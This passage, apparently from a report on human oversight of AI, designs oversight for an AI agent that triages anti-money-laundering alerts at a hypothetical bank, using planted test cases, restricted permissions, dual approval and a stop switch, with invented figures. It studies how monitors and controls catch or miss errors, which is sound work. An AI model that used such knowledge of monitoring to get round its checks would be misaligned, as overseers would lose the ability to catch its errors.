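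Even 300 would prove something only about errors like the planted ones, and only if the analysts couldn't recognise them as tests. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. It helps to vary the errors, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer of financial summaries with mistakes such as transposed digits, an out-of-date period and another company's figure. The bank could copy mistakes from its past cases, but it can't plant a laundering method that nobody at the bank has heard of.

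### A route for customers to object

Letting customers object to a decision can bring in facts missing from the file, as the right to review can for consumer loans. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues on moral grounds that people need room to understand and question decisions about them, but this is not evidence that appeals reduce errors. Handling objections also takes staff time.

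Customer appeals are a poor check on money laundering reports. UK law generally prevents a bank from telling customers that it has reported them, so they cannot contest the report. They can object to a blocked payment or a closed account, and the bank could send the objection to an analyst who wasn't involved in the decision.

### Trials of interfaces and work design

Changing what reviewers see on the screen is cheaper than hiring more of them, but recent trials give little reason to expect large gains. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions shown alongside different explanations. The explanations changed how often people relied on the AI, but not how accurate people's answers were or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People who saw the most persuasive explanations took much longer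 to answer, so the bank would pay for the extra time without getting better decisions.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) randomly assigned people to work without AI or with one of four interfaces, and analysed the results of 290 of them. One interface gave only a recommendation, two added an explanation or a way to explore alternatives, and one offered evidence without a recommendation. The study measured people's readiness to say yes separately from their ability to tell cases apart, and found that equal performance hid a bias. In anti-money-laundering work, two interfaces could produce the same number of errors, but one might lead analysts to miss launderers and the other to report innocent customers.

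Restricting reviewers' choices had a similarly limited effect. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, reducing the possible actions from six to four or two did not make people more accurate or faster. Only people limited to a single action did better.

Other researchers have tried to improve the work of overseeing AI. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had graded students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers. Most began by regrading every answer, which they later judged inefficient. Many found the work frustrating or felt useless.

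In four workshops, the participants then designed interfaces they would prefer. Some removed the "accept" button for individual tests because it encouraged them to regrade everything. Others sorted the answers so they could start where the AI was least confident, or concentrate on students who had narrowly failed. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory of work design in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They drew up twelve points for designers to consider, such as whether overseers can see the effect of their corrections. They did not test whether following these points improves oversight.

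In a follow-up, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tried some of the ideas in a real job. For three months, they followed eight university tutors who were reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. After two months, they added features that let tutors choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with colleagues and message students, among other things. They also changed the assistant once in response to the tutors' feedback.

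The tutors liked choosing conversations and sharing them, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. But they found the task repetitive and doubted that their corrections mattered. The researchers conclude that no interface can make up for tutors being unable to see how a correction affects what the system does next. The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't establish how much the features helped. It also examined the tutors' experience of the work, not how many errors they caught. For a bank, the lesson is probably to tell analysts what resulted from their overrides.

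### The desk redesigned

The hypothetical bank can now reorganize its alert-review team. The team has six analysts, who together work about 900 hours a month, and an AI agent that proposes whether to close or escalate each alert.

The vendor's contract requires it to notify the bank of every update and lets the bank refuse one. Before accepting an update, the bank runs planted transactions through a copy of the model. The update could still have a fault that these transactions don't reveal.

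The builder adds trade documents and company-register records to the analysts' files but cannot release a change alone. The agent can read those records but cannot send payments. The builder and the tester may still make the same wrong assumption about the data.

**Threshold setter.** A second person who has seen an estimate of the missed cases must approve every change to the threshold. Any pause in a rule ends automatically after 90 days unless both people renew it, so a forgotten pause can't last for years. The two may still set the threshold too high because reviewing more alerts would cost more.

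Analysts in the reviewer position no longer check all 10,395 alerts. They work through a mixed queue, with 20 minutes for each case, and record their own judgement before the software shows them the agent's proposal or where the case came from.

| Cases in the monthly queue (invented) | Number | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts the agent would escalate | 508 | 350 |
| Alerts the agent would close, mostly those it is least sure of | 1,000 of 9,887 | 25 |
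| Transactions just below the threshold | 1,000 of 5,000 | 12 |
| Planted cases | 30 | Known to the supervisor |

Reviewing the queue takes 846 hours, leaving 54 hours for a second analyst to examine some of the cases where the first disagreed with the agent. About 15% of the real cases are suspicious, which should help the analysts stay alert, and they see enough ordinary customers to keep their skills.

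A simulation of errors in SNAP, the US food-aid programme, supports reviewing some cases that the software didn't flag. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), when the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only the AI's flags, and 25 reached it when they also did ordinary review. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but ordinary review helps because it can find errors that the AI never flags, and this is also true at the desk.

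**Supervisor.** The supervisor needs a second person's approval to change the agent's instructions, which makes it harder for the supervisor to protect a friend's company. If the backlog grows, the supervisor must ask for more staff or a smaller queue and cannot shorten the 20 minutes. The bank judges the supervisor by the results of rechecked decisions and planted cases, not by the number of cases closed. The supervisor and the approver could still collude, and the supervisor may be tempted to make the planted cases easy.

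**Accountable executive.** Each month the executive sees an estimate of missed cases, the results of the rechecks and customers' successful objections. The executive can stop the agent at once, but the six analysts could then handle only about 5,400 alerts at ten minutes each, roughly half the total, and the rest would have to wait.

The redesign does not reduce the bank's salary costs, although the bank would have needed only one analyst if the agent could close alerts by itself. If the analysts recognise 90% of the suspicious cases in their queue, they find 348 a month, compared with 280 when six rushed analysts reviewed every alert. If they also wrongly report 2% of the innocent customers in the queue, they file about 42 needless reports.

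The desk would still miss 152 of the 500 suspicious transactions each month. Analysts would overlook 39 of them, the agent would close 25 that nobody reviewed, and 88 would score below the threshold and never reach the queue. The bank could only estimate the last two figures from its samples, and those estimates would omit any laundering method that neither the software nor the analysts recognised.
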